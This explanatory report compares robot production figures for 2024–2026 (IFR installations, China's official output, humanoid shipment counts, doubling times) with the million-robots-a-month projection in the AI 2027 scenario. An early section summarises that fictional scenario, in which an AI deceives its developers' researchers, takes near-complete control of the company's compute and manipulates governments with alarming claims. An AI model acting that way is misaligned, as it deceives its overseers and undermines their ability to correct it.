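# Robot production capacity in 2024–2026 and the distance to a million robots a month

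## What robot build-up do fast AI scenarios describe, and how is the gap to it measured?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now disagree about how many robots factories can build in a month. An AI program can write, plan and design on a computer, but to dig ore or bolt an axle it needs a machine, or a person willing to follow its instructions. Anyone who expects AI to transform the physical economy soon after it overtakes human experts therefore has to explain where the machines will come from.

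*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a much-discussed month-by-month scenario about a fictional American AI company called OpenBrain. The story splits into two endings in the autumn of 2027. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps going with an AI system that its own researchers have caught deceiving them. In the slowdown ending, the company returns to a weaker, more transparent system and builds up again from there. Both endings include the figure of a million robots a month, but they give different dates for it, and the authors commit to it more firmly in one than in the other.

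### The robot passages in *AI 2027*

By mid-2028 in the race ending, OpenBrain's AI system, Agent-5, is far beyond the best humans in every field and has almost complete control of the company's computing power. It convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese systems tell Beijing the same about America. Both governments respond by creating special economic zones, where AI acts as central planner and the usual red tape does not apply. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for the high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, including on the details of factory construction. Most of the new manufacturing capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones are making a million new robots a month. The wording suggests that this figure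 covers the American and Chinese zones together, and it is not broken down by kind of robot.

Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it were fully self-sufficient, and that trade with the ordinary human economy shortens the doubling time. This rate applies to the whole zone economy once it exists. Robot output has to grow much faster at first, since the zones open and reach a million robots a month within the same year.

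The slowdown ending reaches a million robots a month sooner and describes the build-up in more detail. In February 2028 both countries announce their zones, and OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, starts buying car plants. Because the United States builds about a million cars a month, the scenario estimates that buying and converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. Output of all the new kinds of robot, including general-purpose humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment, is "projected to reach a million units a month by mid-year."

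The 100,000 a month is a rough, undated estimate of what one set of converted car plants could make, assuming one robot for every car they used to make. The million a month is a dated projection that covers every new kind of robot from every source. At one robot per car, a million a month would take every car factory in the United States, so the other 900,000 must come from further plants or from units much simpler than a car. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say which. They also do not say whether the projection comes true, since their chapters for the rest of 2028 describe the zones running and factories working round the clock but give no output figure.

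The word "robot" is also used loosely here, so the target of a million a month includes more than humanoids. Most of the new machines go to factories and construction sites, but according to a footnote, many of these stay in one place and would be better described as new machine tools or laboratory equipment. Many others are weapons, including drones and missiles. Autonomous vehicles count too, so a car plant that switched to a new self-driving model might add to the total with fairly little conversion.

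### What the story takes for granted, and when

In the slowdown ending, the robot build-up depends on AI coming first. Almost a million superhuman AI systems run the factory conversion, telling each worker which piece to install and tracking every supplier's deliveries. The scenario assumes that this makes conversion about five times faster than the switch from cars to tanks and planes in the Second World War, a guess that concerns factories as much as AI. It also assumes that by 2027 several technology companies, including Tesla, have already produced large robot fleets and built the plants to go with them. Production figures for 2024–2026 bear directly on that assumption.

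The forecast dates for the AI have shifted since the scenario was published and are now close to the original ones. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, with medians somewhat later. The next spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), from the research group behind the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that events were running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate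 slowdown; in the scenario it arrives in September 2027.

Others doubt the step from there to AI that beats experts at everything. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, reports that the group gives a 35–65% chance to AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027, and objects that the new evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Progress in other fields may have to wait for data from those fields. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published on 27 November, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. These are all forecasts about AI, and someone could accept the most aggressive of them but still think the robot dates are off by years.

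### Which robots, and which numbers

An industrial robot is a programmable arm or similar multi-axis machine for use in factories. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counts these robots every year. A humanoid robot is a general-purpose machine with a torso, arms and a head or sensor unit, usually on legs, though some counts include wheeled models. Together, these two types are the closest match to the robots in *AI 2027*, most of which do factory and construction work.

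The gap would disappear if the definition of a robot included wheeled robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world produced about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners. That is around 2.75 million a month, well past the target of one million.

Even with the kind of robot settled, people quote at least six different quantities under the name of output.

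| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Production | Robots that a maker finishes in a period |
| Shipments | Robots that a maker sends to customers in a period; lower than production when finished robots pile up or the maker keeps some for itself |
| Installations | Industrial robots that users newly put to work at their sites in a year (the IFR's main measure) |
| Operational stock | All the robots in use at one time |
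| Nameplate capacity | The output a production line is designed to reach when fully running |
| Run rate | Current output, stated as if it continued for a full month or year |

The differences can be large. Factories in China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while the country's operational stock was above two million, according to IFR figures in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Here's how robots and AI are already reshaping the Chinese economy*. How much work robots can do today depends on the stock. The scenario's million a month refers to new machines, so this report compares it with production, or with shipments or installations where makers do not publish production figures.

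Nameplate capacity misleads in a different way, because a company can announce it before the line has made anything. Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids, has a stated target of 10,000 robots a year for its RoboFab plant, but Denain and Rivière put the plant's actual output at around 150 to 500. Treating the target as present production would overstate output by a factor of twenty or more.

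Run rates are less misleading, but they overstate a year's output when production is growing fast. If a maker doubles its output every six months, its December production multiplied by twelve is about 1.7 times the number of robots it made that year. The race ending's million a month is also a rate, reached at the end of 2028, so it does not imply that the zones built twelve million robots during 2028.

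### Counting in doublings

Growth by multiplication is easier to reason about in doublings than in units. The number of doublings between a starting output and a goal is

doublings = log₂(target ÷ baseline)

where the baseline is present output, the target is the output in question, and log₂, the base-2 logarithm, gives the number of times one must multiply by two to get from the first to the second. Take an invented maker that produces 1,000 robots a month and wants to produce 8,000. The ratio is 8, and log₂ 8 is 3: from 1,000 to 2,000, then 4,000, then 8,000. If its doubling time, the time output takes to grow twofold, is six months, the climb takes eighteen months. The sum also works backwards. A maker that promises the same increase within half a year is promising to double every two months, and one can ask whether anybody has done that.

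Both sides of the ratio have to cover the same kind of robot over the same length of time. Comparing a yearly figure with a monthly target understates the gap by a factor of twelve, or 3.6 doublings, which would take nearly two years at a six-month doubling time. Using China's operational stock instead of its yearly installations understates the gap by about 2.8 doublings, and using RoboFab's target instead of its output understates it by between 4.3 and 6.1. The two figures in the slowdown ending, 100,000 and a million, are 3.3 doublings apart.

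The main advantage of measuring the gap in doublings is that it limits the effect of smaller errors in production counts, which is useful because robot makers publish patchy numbers. If two careful counts of humanoid production differ by a factor of two, the distance to any target changes by exactly one doubling, however far off the target is.

The formula's weakness is that it treats every doubling as equally hard. Going from 1,000 robots a month to 2,000 requires room and parts for another 1,000, while the last doubling before a million requires them for another 500,000, as much new output as all the earlier growth combined. Denain and Rivière make this point about humanoids, noting that fast doubling is much easier to sustain from a few hundred units than from half a million. The number of doublings left measures the distance to a million robots a month, but a recent doubling time is only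 a first guess at how fast production will grow.

### Why the baseline matters to the dispute

The starting number matters much more for robots than for software. Once a company has trained a capable AI system, it can run as many copies as its computers will hold, and Forethought's *The industrial explosion* puts that number in the millions almost immediately. The same work argues that explosive industrial growth will follow explosive growth in AI, but it expects factories to take years to produce millions of humanoid robots, even after engineers have perfected them. Each robot needs motors, gearboxes, sensors and a place on an assembly line. A breakthrough in robot software could spread overnight to every suitable robot already built, but it would not immediately increase the number of robots.

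How much of an obstacle this is depends partly on how many robot bodies AI would need. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate on when AI could sustain itself, one side argues that the necessary intelligence might exist within ten years but the robots to act on it would not. The other side replies that if AI became good enough to operate the bodies that exist today, it might have quite a lot of them, since about 10,000 are made a year and production is growing. Both arguments depend on how many robots are made and how fast that number grows.

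In their slowdown passage, Kokotajlo and colleagues start from production of a million cars a month, rather than from the low figure for robot production, and consider how much of that capacity could be converted to robots. If a car plant needs little more than a good design and expert direction to start making robots, then current robot output is a poor guide to how long the ramp (the climb from first units to full volume) would take. But a converted plant still has to buy robot parts. If the suppliers of those parts are sized for today's robot industry, the ramp still starts from today's robot numbers, however many car plants are available.

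## How many industrial robots are made, and how fast is output growing?

Factories around the world installed a record 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, or about 50,000 a month, according to IFR figures reported by the journalist Popa (2026) in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*. The IFR's yearly count is the closest thing the industry has to a census. China's statistics office counts output instead of installations, and its 2025 total for China alone was 773,074 robots, more than the IFR's figure for the whole world. The two measures differ even more on growth. At their 2025 growth rates, IFR installations would double in 6.6 years and Chinese output in 2.8 years.

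### What the IFR counts

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) follows ISO, the international standards body, in defining an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". An axis is one independent direction in which the machine can move or turn. The usual six-axis factory arm qualifies, but a two-axis device that only lifts parts and sets them down does not. Size doesn't matter, so a tabletop arm that packs cosmetics counts as one robot, as does a machine that swings car bodies around.

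The IFR counts robots in the country where they are installed. Worldwide, installations are a reasonable proxy for production, because makers won't keep building robots for long if nobody installs them. But they can be a poor proxy for a single country's production. The United States, for example, installed 34,200 robots in 2024 but has few makers of its own and imports most of its robots from Japan and Europe, according to The Robot Report's *IFR* (2025).

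The same article put the world's operational stock at 4,664,000 robots in 2024. Adding the 603,000 installed in 2025 would give 5.27 million, but the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports growth of only 9%, to 5 million, or about 5.08 million before rounding. So roughly 180,000 robots dropped out of the count during the year, and about three in ten new robots only replaced old ones.

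China accounted for almost all of the growth in robot installations in 2025. It installed 295,000 robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). In 2025 it installed 354,000, or 59% of the world total. Installations in the rest of the world rose from 247,000 to 249,000. American installations rose 12% to almost 38,500, but Japan's fell 19% to 36,219 and Germany's fell 8% to under 25,000.

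### Why China's official output is higher

The 773,074 figure comes from *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025*, one of the National Bureau of Statistics' monthly tables on Chinese industrial output. Production differs from installations because it includes exports and excludes imports. It also includes robots that foreign companies build in their Chinese plants.

Exports cannot explain the whole gap, though. Even if Chinese factories had made every industrial robot installed worldwide in 2025, they would have made 603,000, which is 170,000 fewer than the official figure.

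The Bureau's notes on its method don't explain the gap either. It surveys only firms with a yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan (roughly $3 million), which should make its total lower, not higher. It says it removes double counting within company groups that operate in several regions. Unsold robots could explain a small part of the gap. Chinese industry as a whole sold 96.4% of its output in 2025, and if robot makers were typical, about 28,000 robots went unsold.

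The most likely remaining explanation is that the Bureau's count uses a looser definition of an industrial robot. Its table lists "industrial robots" but doesn't define them. If firms report simpler manipulators with fewer than three axes, or unfinished arms that another firm completes and reports again, the total would be well above the IFR's. The IFR could also be missing some Chinese makers, though it is unlikely to be missing many, since its executive board includes the head of Efort, a Chinese robot maker, and the secretary general of the China Robotics Industry Alliance.

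| Industrial robots | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed worldwide | 542,000 | 603,000 | 655,000 (forecast) |
| Installed in China | 295,000 | 354,000 | |
| Installed elsewhere | 247,000 | 249,000 | |
| China's official output | about 604,000 (implied) | 773,074 | 537,689 (January–June) |

The table's official output for 2024, about 604,000 robots, is calculated back from the 28.0% growth the Bureau reported for 2025. The total published for 2024 was lower than the 595,000 robots made in the first nine months of 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's industrial robot production overtakes 2024 levels amid automation drive*. Both 2024 figures can be correct, because the set of firms in the survey changes every year and the Bureau calculates growth on a set that is as consistent as possible. Dividing the published 2025 total by the published 2024 total gives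 growth of at least 30%, some of it from firms that had only just become big enough to count.

The running totals also seem to change after publication. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Industrial Production Operation in October 2025* lists 602,702 robots for the first ten months and 57,858 for October alone. That leaves about 545,000 for the first nine months, 50,000 fewer than the press reported a few weeks earlier. A discrepancy of that size hardly affects an estimate measured in doublings, but it is a reason not to read much into any single month.

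China's industrial robot output has continued to grow quickly in 2026. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Industrial Production Operation in June 2026* puts output for the first half at 537,689, up 28.0% on a year earlier. Xinhua reported year-on-year increases of 29.1% for the first three quarters (*前三季度我国工业机器人产量同比增长29.1%*, 2026) and 26.0% for October (*10月份我国工业机器人产量同比增长26%*, 2026). If growth is 28% for the full year, the official total for 2026 will be about 990,000, compared with a million a month in the scenario.

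The IFR's number is the safer baseline because it covers the whole world and has a published definition. Using the Chinese number instead would raise the baseline by only about a third of a doubling, but the choice matters much more for the growth rate.

### The makers and their spare capacity

Four companies have long led the industry: Fanuc and Yaskawa of Japan, the Swiss-Swedish group ABB, and KUKA of Germany, which now belongs to the Chinese appliance maker Midea. Their Chinese competitors include Estun, Inovance and Efort. In 2024 Chinese makers outsold foreign ones in China for the first time, with 57% of the market, up from 47% in 2023.

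Chinese makers' share of their home market varies widely by industry. In 2024 they supplied 90% of the robots that went to China's metal and machinery firms, 59% in electronics and only 31% in car plants, according to the IFR. In 2025 they sold 195,000 robots at home, 15% more than the year before, but their share of the market fell to 55% because foreign suppliers' sales grew by 27%. Record robot purchases by Chinese carmakers that year probably helped the foreign suppliers.

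It is harder to establish how many robots these companies could make if buyers wanted more. The IFR's releases split sales between Chinese and foreign suppliers but not by company, and neither the releases nor the Bureau's tables include plant capacity. The only clue here is indirect: Chinese plants made 57,858 robots in October 2025 and 90,116 in December. Companies can't build and fill many new factories in two months, so the plants appear to have been running far below capacity in October.

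Some of that jump is probably an artefact of timing, because October includes a week-long national holiday and firms may book a lot of output at the end of a quarter. It is fairer to compare the busy months with the average. December's output was 40% above the monthly average for 2025, and June 2026, at 110,702, was 24% above the average for its half-year. Perhaps the industry could raise output by about 24–40% with its existing plants, if it could sustain its best month all year. That would be useful in a surge, but it is less than half the increase needed to double output.

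The foreign makers also seem to have had some spare capacity. Their sales in China rose 27% from 2024, an increase of over 30,000 robots. Installations outside China did not fall, so most of the increase probably came from extra production or from stock, unless Chinese exporters took over many of the foreign makers' sales elsewhere.

### How fast the market doubles

A yearly growth rate converts into a doubling time by

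doubling time in years = 1 ÷ log₂(1 + growth rate)

At 11% annual growth, output doubles in about 6.6 years (1 ÷ log₂ 1.11). The doubling time depends a great deal on the period over which growth is measured.

| Measure and period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World installations, 2022–2025 | about 3% | about 24 years |
| World installations, 2015–2025 | 9% | 8.0 years |
| World installations, 2024–2025 | 11% | 6.6 years |
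| World installations, IFR forecast for 2025–2029 | 7.5% | 9.6 years |
| China's official output, 2024–2025 | 28% | 2.8 years |

The ten-year growth rate is the best summary of the world market. Installations rose from 254,000 in 2015 to 603,000 in 2025, or about 9% a year, a rate at which they double every eight years. Growth of 11% in 2025 was above that average but in line with the longer trend. The three-year rate is so low because it starts from a peak in 2022, after which installations fell slightly by 2024.

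The IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. These forecasts deserve some scepticism, because those made a year earlier were too low. The IFR had expected 575,000 installations in 2025, which was 28,000 too few, and growth of around 10% a year in China, where the market then grew by 20%. It now expects Chinese growth of 5% to 10% a year until 2029, while China's official output is growing at nearly 30%. That is only one year of missed forecasts, and the official series may include machines that the IFR would not count, but it would not be surprising if the 2026 forecast also proved too low. CGTN (2026) reported that Chinese makers of reducers, the precision gearboxes in robot joints, raised output by 73.3% in the first four months of 2026, much faster growth than that of the robot makers.

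### Why growth has been slow, and what that implies for a surge

Most customers buy robots when they build or refit a plant, so demand varies sharply from year to year. China's car industry cut its installations by 12% in 2024 and raised them by 38% in 2025. In Brazil, the car industry's installations tripled in 2025 to almost 2,100, most likely because Chinese carmakers were investing there. Tax breaks also affect demand. British firms installed a record 3,800 robots in 2023, while a generous tax deduction was available, and 2,500 the year after it ended.

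New markets have also been unreliable. Chinese food and drink makers bought 86% more robots in 2024, but Popa notes that they bought 37% fewer in 2025. Installations in Chinese textiles fell by 92%, from 5,700 to fewer than 500. China's electronics, car, and metal and machinery firms together bought about 59,000 more robots in 2025. This equals the country's entire increase, so smaller uses together added nothing.

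The cost of integration holds back many of those smaller uses. Before an arm can do useful work, someone has to choose a gripper, design the work cell around the arm, make it safe and program the task. In the United States, specialist firms called system integrators do this. A car plant can spread the expense over years of identical welds, but a small firm that changes its products every few months often can't. The IFR expects AI, machine vision and easier programming to lower these costs. If they fell sharply, demand could rise a lot without any improvement in the arm.

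In principle, there is room for many more robots. South Korea has 1,066 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, and the world average is 152, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). If every country matched South Korea, the world would have about 35 million industrial robots instead of 5 million. Adding the other 30 million at the 2025 pace would take fifty years, even if none were retired. However, South Korea has installed around 31,000 robots a year since 2019 with no upward trend, so profitable new uses for today's kind of robot seem to run out eventually.

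The eight-year doubling time is therefore a poor guide to what the industry could produce after a demand shock (a sudden large rise in demand), because it reflects how many robots customers wanted at the going price. At that rate, a twentyfold increase would take over thirty years. But where demand did jump, suppliers met it. For example, China's metal and machinery firms nearly doubled their yearly installations between 2023 and 2025, to 78,700.

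That example is limited because makers can meet one customer group's extra demand with robots that would otherwise have gone to another, which they cannot do if everyone wants more at once. The closest thing to an industry-wide test is China's growth of 28% a year, which shows that a very large robot industry can double in under three years with ordinary commercial demand. These figures give little evidence about whether it could double in six months under extraordinary demand.

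Slow growth also supports the sceptics' case, because robot makers and their suppliers build plants for the sales they expect. With sales rising by 7% or 10% a year, they have had no commercial reason to keep enough idle factories to meet ten times the present demand.

### Professional service robots

The IFR counts service robots, which do useful tasks for people or equipment at home or at work, separately from industrial robots. It reports that makers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots, the kind businesses and hospitals buy, in 2025. That was 24% more than the year before, and 117,000 of them were for transport and logistics. If sales kept growing by 24% a year, they would double in a little over three years, but that rate comes from a single year, and growth in 2024 was only 9%.

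Including professional service robots brings the 2025 total to about 850,000, or 71,000 a month, half a doubling above industrial robots alone. It is debatable how many of the service robots belong in a comparison with *AI 2027*. A warehouse cart that carries boxes would be useful in a fast build-up, but many such machines have no arms and could not assemble anything.

China's official count of service robots doesn't help measure industrial robot output. The National Bureau of Statistics recorded 18.6 million service robots in 2025, which makes sense only if most are household machines such as the vacuum cleaners in Denain and Rivière's estimate. That figure is 24 times the one for industrial robots, which appears directly above it in the table, so a headline about Chinese "robot output" could refer to either.

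## How many humanoid robots are made worldwide, and why do the counts disagree?

Humanoid robots have no census like the IFR's. Market research firms, Chinese industry bodies and robot makers all publish totals, and the research firm IDC describes the data as fragmented and without a standard benchmark. Estimates for 2025 range from 13,000 robots to about 18,000. Estimates for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 40,000.

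### The totals for 2024 and 2025

Most estimates for 2024 are worked backwards from figures for later years. Tarre (2026), in *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*, reports that the research firm IDC counted almost 18,000 shipments in 2025, about 508% more than the year before, which implies roughly 3,000 in 2024. Omdia, another research firm, forecast in a July 2024 press release, *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027*, that shipments would reach 38,000 in 2030 after growing 83% a year, which implies only about 1,000 in 2024. Denain and Rivière estimate that makers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months, which implies about 4,000 in 2024. IDC's 3,000 is probably the best of the three, since it comes from a count made after the year had ended.

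Estimates for 2025 range from about 13,000 robots, Omdia's figure as reported by the technology news site TechNode, to IDC's 18,000. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) gives the same number for installations as Denain and Rivière give for production. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) cites a Chinese report from March 2026 that put China's shipments at about 14,400, or 84.7% of the world total, which implies about 17,000 worldwide.

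Omdia's figure is probably too low. Omdia counted 4,200 robots from Unitree, one of the two largest makers, but Unitree reported 5,511 in its listing prospectus. Using Unitree's number would raise Omdia's total to about 14,300. By June, Fortune (2026) was citing Omdia as counting more than 5,000 robots from Unitree and "more than 13,000" worldwide.

The prospectus also shows that Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales. Production was only 4% above shipments, so shipments are a fair substitute for production, at least for a maker whose robots sell as fast as it can build them.

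### Five counts for the first half of 2026

The research firm Smart Analytics Global has the lowest count for the first half of 2026, about 19,100 robots, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. IDC counted almost 25,000, as reported in IT Home's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026).

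Two Chinese industry bodies published much higher numbers. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance put shipments by Chinese makers alone at over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 reported more than 40,000 from China, or 97% of the world total, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

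| Who counted | Which robots | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | Worldwide | 5,100 | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Worldwide | about 5,500 (implied by growth) | over 22,000 |
| IDC | Worldwide | about 4,700 (implied by growth) | almost 25,000 |
| Application alliance | From Chinese makers | | over 30,000 |
| Committee of 100 | From China | | over 40,000 |

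The highest of the three research firms' counts is less than 50% above the lowest, and much of the difference is in their figures for individual makers. Unitree and the Shanghai company AgiBot lead all three counts.

| First half of 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint Research | 9,700 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| IDC | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 |

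IDC has the highest total of the three but the lowest figure for Unitree. Its total is higher only because it counts more than twice as many robots from smaller makers as either of the other firms does. For 2025, IDC likewise counted nearly 8,000 robots from makers outside the top two, while Omdia counted fewer than 4,000. IDC may have better coverage of small Chinese companies, or it may count models that the other firms leave out.

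Better coverage of small makers might explain the alliance's number, but it is unlikely to explain the committee's. IDC's China team tracks around 90% of global humanoid shipments maker by maker. Even if IDC's total left out the other tenth, adding it would bring the world total to about 28,000. For China to have shipped 40,000, the makers outside the top two would have had to ship at least 23,000. The third-largest, Galbot, shipped about 1,100 by Counterpoint's count, so reaching 23,000 would take about twenty more companies of its size. That is possible, since China has more than 140 robot makers, but it would mean that three research firms had all missed most of the market outside the two leaders.

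The committee more likely counted something else. Liao warns against comparing its 40,000 with the 14,400 that the earlier Chinese report gave for 2025, because neither report disclosed how it counted shipments. The committee's figure is therefore best treated as an upper bound.

### What counts as a humanoid, and as a shipment

IDC and Counterpoint both count wheeled humanoids, so including them doesn't explain why the two firms' counts differ. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) lists wheeled humanoids as one of the fastest-growing categories. Counterpoint includes AgiBot's G series, which Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) describes as wheeled.

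Small robots might explain more of the disagreement. IDC calls a humanoid full-size if it is at least 1.5 metres tall, according to Zhang in *2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景*. Only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 humanoids that AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size, CGTN reported, using IDC's data. In 2026 IDC noted the first real shipments of small, cheap humanoids to households, which buy them online for children's education or for companionship. One Chinese model, Noetix's Bumi, costs less than $1,600. A firm that counts all these machines will get a higher total than one that leaves out toys, but the extra robots couldn't work in a factory.

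IDC's revenue figures suggest that the mix of robots in its count changes a lot from one half-year to the next. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the average price fell from around $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to just under $30,000 a year later. But IDC put revenue for the whole of 2025 at about $440 million, or roughly $24,000 a robot, so the average for the second half of 2025 must have been near $20,000. It is unlikely that prices for the same models nearly halved and then rose by half. Many small models probably shipped in late 2025, though IDC may also have revised its earlier figures.

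The counts disagree partly over robots that makers keep for themselves. Counterpoint gave Tesla nearly 5% of the 2025 market, or about 800 robots. IDC described Tesla's humanoid as still in internal testing, and Omdia credited the company with a few hundred at most. Including or excluding Tesla's robots could change a world total of 16,000 by about 5%, much less than the gap between IDC and Omdia. Robots kept in-house would matter more if Chinese makers were keeping large numbers to collect training data and the committee had counted them.

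Including orders could inflate a count much more. IDC estimated that cumulative orders had passed 35,000 by the end of 2025, about twice the year's shipments, and reported the two figures separately. An industry body that asked its members for "orders and deliveries" could easily arrive at 40,000. No direct evidence shows that the committee did this.

Rented robots are harder to count consistently. Counterpoint includes AgiBot's small X2, which is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for shows, in AgiBot's shipments. But when a maker rents out a robot directly, there is no sale, so one research firm could count it as a shipment and another could leave it out.

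The research firms also depend on what makers disclose. Omdia, IDC and Counterpoint all estimated AgiBot's 2025 shipments at 5,100 to 5,200, probably because AgiBot had published a figure. Their early estimates for Unitree ranged from 4,200 to about 5,000, and all turned out lower than the company's own number. Agreement among the three firms is therefore weaker confirmation than three independent counts would be.

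### Does China account for 78% or 97%?

Chinese makers built nearly all the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, but customers outside China bought a fair number of them. Most of the apparent conflict over China's share comes from confusing the share Chinese makers produced with the share Chinese customers bought. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) presented IDC's figure as the share that China shipped, but IT Home's longer account shows that it is the Chinese market's share. Koetsier cites IDC for both numbers, with Chinese makers shipping 95% of the robots and Chinese customers buying about 78%. Smart Analytics Global puts these shares at over 97% and over 85%.

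IDC's two shares imply that Chinese makers sent at least 4,000 humanoids abroad in six months. They also imply that all makers outside China combined accounted for only about 1,250 robots, and Smart Analytics Global's figures imply fewer than 600. Chinese makers' share is the right one for measuring production capacity.

The same confusion may explain the claim that China's share of shipments rose from 84.7% in 2025 to 97% in 2026. IDC put Chinese makers' share at 95% in 2025, while Counterpoint put the share of robots installed in China at just over 80%. The two Chinese reports that gave the 84.7% and 97% figures may have measured different things, and Chinese makers' share may have changed little.

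### How fast shipments double

Smart Analytics Global's counts give the simplest growth estimate because they cover the same half of two successive years. Shipments rose from roughly 5,100 in the first half of 2025, as TechNode reported, to 19,100 in the first half of 2026. That is a 3.75-fold increase, or 1.9 doublings (log₂ 3.75) in twelve months, so shipments doubled about every 6.3 months. Counterpoint's growth figure of nearly 300% implies a doubling time of 6 months, and IDC's 432% implies 5 months.

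Both figures in a growth calculation should come from the same source. Dividing the committee's 40,000 by Smart Analytics Global's 5,100 gives about three doublings in a year, or one every four months, but much of that apparent growth comes from the change of source.

Growth may have slowed since the summer. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Monthly shipments averaged about 3,700 in the first half and 5,300 in the third quarter. The midpoints of those periods are four and a half months apart, so the doubling time was about 8 months. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because it covers only one quarter and both totals are rounded, but it makes a doubling time below six months look less likely for the end of 2026.

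### Why growth from a small base is weak evidence

Each doubling of output takes more new capacity than the one before, and humanoid makers have so far had to add little. Average monthly humanoid shipments rose by about 2,300 between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, by Smart Analytics Global's count. By comparison, China's monthly output of industrial robots rose by 32,000 between October and December 2025.

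The growth also comes largely from two companies, AgiBot and Unitree, which made about three-quarters of the robots in Smart Analytics Global's count. AgiBot was founded in 2023 and only began mass-producing two of its main models in 2025. A young company's output multiplies quickly as its first production line reaches capacity, regardless of how fast the industry grows in the long run, so the recent doubling time partly reflects how long it takes to start up a line.

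Denain and Rivière are also cautious because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, not productive work, so current growth is weak evidence about a market in which robots replace labour. IDC's figures for 2026 still fit this description, with 69% of shipments going to research and education, performances and government data-collection centres. These buyers could stop buying once they have enough robots to study or show. But robots that could do most manual work would have a far larger market, so today's demand might equally understate future growth.

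In Denain and Rivière's scenario, the doubling time for humanoid production lengthens from six months to about nine by the end of 2027. If it stayed at six months, they calculate, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, which they don't believe will happen. They put more trust in the trend for four-legged robots, whose makers produced about 81,000 in 2025 and had been doubling output every ten months. Still, they count the humanoid trend as some evidence of fast growth. Low demand has given humanoid makers little reason to build highly automated lines or efficient supply chains, and such investments could keep output growing quickly as the easy early gains run out.

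### What the forecasters expect

The research firms and banks expect growth to continue but to slow down.

| Forecaster | 2026 | 2030 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 60,000 | 500,000 | 16 months from 2026 |
| Morgan Stanley (China only) | 50,000 | 446,000 | 15 months from 2026 |
| IDC | | over 750,000 | 11 months from 2025 |

Morgan Stanley's forecast is narrower than the others because it excludes prototypes, trial units and robots for internal use, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). Omdia, forecasting further ahead, expects annual shipments to pass a million by the early 2030s and, as Gizmochina (2026) reported, to reach nearly 2.6 million by 2035.

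These forecasts have often been wrong, mostly because they were too low. In 2024 Omdia forecast that the world would reach 38,000 humanoids a year in 2030, but Counterpoint counted more than that in the first nine months of 2026. Morgan Stanley forecast 14,000 for China at the start of 2026, then doubled that to 28,000 and raised it to 50,000 in June. IDC raised its 2030 forecast from 510,000 in April to more than 750,000 in September. Counterpoint's August forecast of over 50,000 for 2026 also looks low, since makers would need to ship only 12,000 in the last quarter to reach it, fewer than they shipped in the third.

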